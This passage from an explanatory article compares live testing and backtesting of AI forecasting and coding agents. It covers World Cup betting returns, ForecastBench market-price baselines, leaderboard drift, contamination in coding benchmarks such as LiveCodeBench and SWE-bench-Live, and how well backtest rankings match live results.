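| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 58% | −18.1% |
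| Grok | 0.471 | 5% | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 14% | +3.7% |

All four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none beat the market. They may even have had an advantage in the knockout matches, because they were compared with bookmakers' opening odds, which could be older than the information the models found.

There were probably too few bets for the returns to show that the models differ in the quality of their decisions, though the researchers treat them as evidence of this. If a model placed 104 equal bets at even odds, luck alone would give its return a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so Grok's 10.3% is only about one standard error above zero. Claude's return is even noisier because most of its 73 bets were on less likely results. The models clearly differed in how readily they bet against the market,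 but one tournament can't establish how much that costs.

### What live testing can't fix

A forecast stored before the outcome exists can't benefit from a later web page, a remembered result, a search engine's later ranking, or the evaluator choosing a question because it had already resolved. Live testing therefore prevents every form of temporal leakage, but it doesn't stop an agent from copying somebody else's forecast.

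Paleka and colleagues warn that a claim to match human forecasters may be circular if the model can see those forecasters' predictions. On ForecastBench, the prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the deadline. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without that price. On market questions, they score 51.5 without it, little better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that submitting the price as the forecast would score 70.9.

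Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a false-discovery correction for the number of entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing better, though the superforecasters had seen the price too. On these questions, how an entry's score compares with the price's is much more informative than the entry's score alone.

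An agent's forecasts can also be close to the market's without an obvious attempt to copy them. Gemini mentioned betting odds in only 12% of its World Cup forecasts, yet its probabilities for the first-named team correlated at about 0.97 with the market's. It may have picked up the odds indirectly from articles whose writers knew them, or reached similar conclusions from the same facts as the market.

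Live samples are often small, and many of the questions depend on one another. On 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by an average of 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Even a large number of forecasts can contain few independent tests. ForecastBench takes up to eight forecasts on each data question, and eight predictions about one share price depend on one another.

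Rankings can therefore change a lot. FutureSearch entered 11 fortnightly Metaculus contests between June and October 2026 and finished between 1st and 17th. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board in March. By April, three of the models ranked below them as more questions resolved.

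Waiting longer gives better evidence, but developers may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The delay also favours questions that resolve quickly. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so they are nearly settled when the agent sees them.

Scores from different periods can't be compared directly, because the questions differ. Even an adjusted score can drift. ForecastBench calculates its index for market questions as

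100(1 − √(A + C)),

where A is how much worse a forecaster's Brier score is than the market's, and C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. For the superforecasters, A is fixed at −0.0173. In April 2026, C was about 0.056, which gave them an index of 80.3. By August, harder questions had raised C to 0.077 and their index was 75.6. They had lost 4.7 points without making a single new forecast. A reader should therefore compare two systems on the same day's leaderboard, or compare their values of A.

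### Fresh and private coding tasks

Coding benchmarks are harder to make live because the tests that grade a repair usually come with the original fix. By the time a public task enters such a benchmark, the fix is already online.

Some benchmarks add recent tasks to limit memorization. LiveCodeBench (2024) collects dated problems from programming contests, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training cutoff. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published from around its release onward, which suggests that its training data included some of the earlier ones. SWE-bench-Live (2025) applies the idea to bug reports, starting with 1,319 tasks from reports filed since 2024.

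A new task protects against leakage only temporarily. Suppose a project's maintainers merge a fix on 3 June and a benchmark adds a task based on it on 1 July. A model released in May can't remember the fix, but an agent with web access can look it up as soon as the task is added. A model trained on text up to September may also remember it. The evaluator therefore has to block network access from the start and stop using the task for models whose training data extends past 3 June. Replacing tasks also changes the benchmark's difficulty, so to compare a new model with an old one, the evaluator has to run both on the new tasks.

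A coding test could be fully live if agents worked on bugs that nobody had fixed yet. The evaluator would store each agent's repair, wait for the maintainers to merge their own, and then run the maintainers' tests on the stored repair. But many reported bugs never get fixed, and those that do may be unrepresentative. The maintainers' tests may also require details that are missing from the bug report, a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

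When a task comes from private code, the fix stays off the public web for as long as the owner keeps it private. Scale AI built part of SWE-Bench Pro from companies' private repositories, and Cursor uses private tasks for its own benchmark. But when an evaluator runs a model on the model developer's servers, the developer receives the code, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on it.

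### The same agent in a backtest and live

In finance, a strategy's launch date makes it easy to compare its backtest with its live record. Direct comparisons for AI agents are rare. In the best controlled one, Tao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same questions with search results recorded live and with date-filtered results from one search service. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was less than half as high with the date-filtered results.

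*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of its search results. They then ran it live on 64 prediction markets in August 2025, but these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's, so the live test neither confirmed nor contradicted the backtest.

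FutureSearch's results give some evidence about whether backtest rankings hold up in live tests. Its system came first in a backtest called Bench to the Future, second of 284 in Metaculus's live summer tournament, and 19th on ForecastBench. This is encouraging, because a system that had won the backtest through leaks would probably have done worse live. But FutureSearch designed the backtest, the competitors were different each time, and the ForecastBench rank is that of its best entry out of several.

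Chai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between screened backtests and live questions, which also suggests that a well-sealed backtest can rank agents in roughly the right order, but they compared only five methods. Repeating Tao and colleagues' comparison with a dozen different agents would be a better test, because it would show whether later search results change the agents' ranking as well as their scores.
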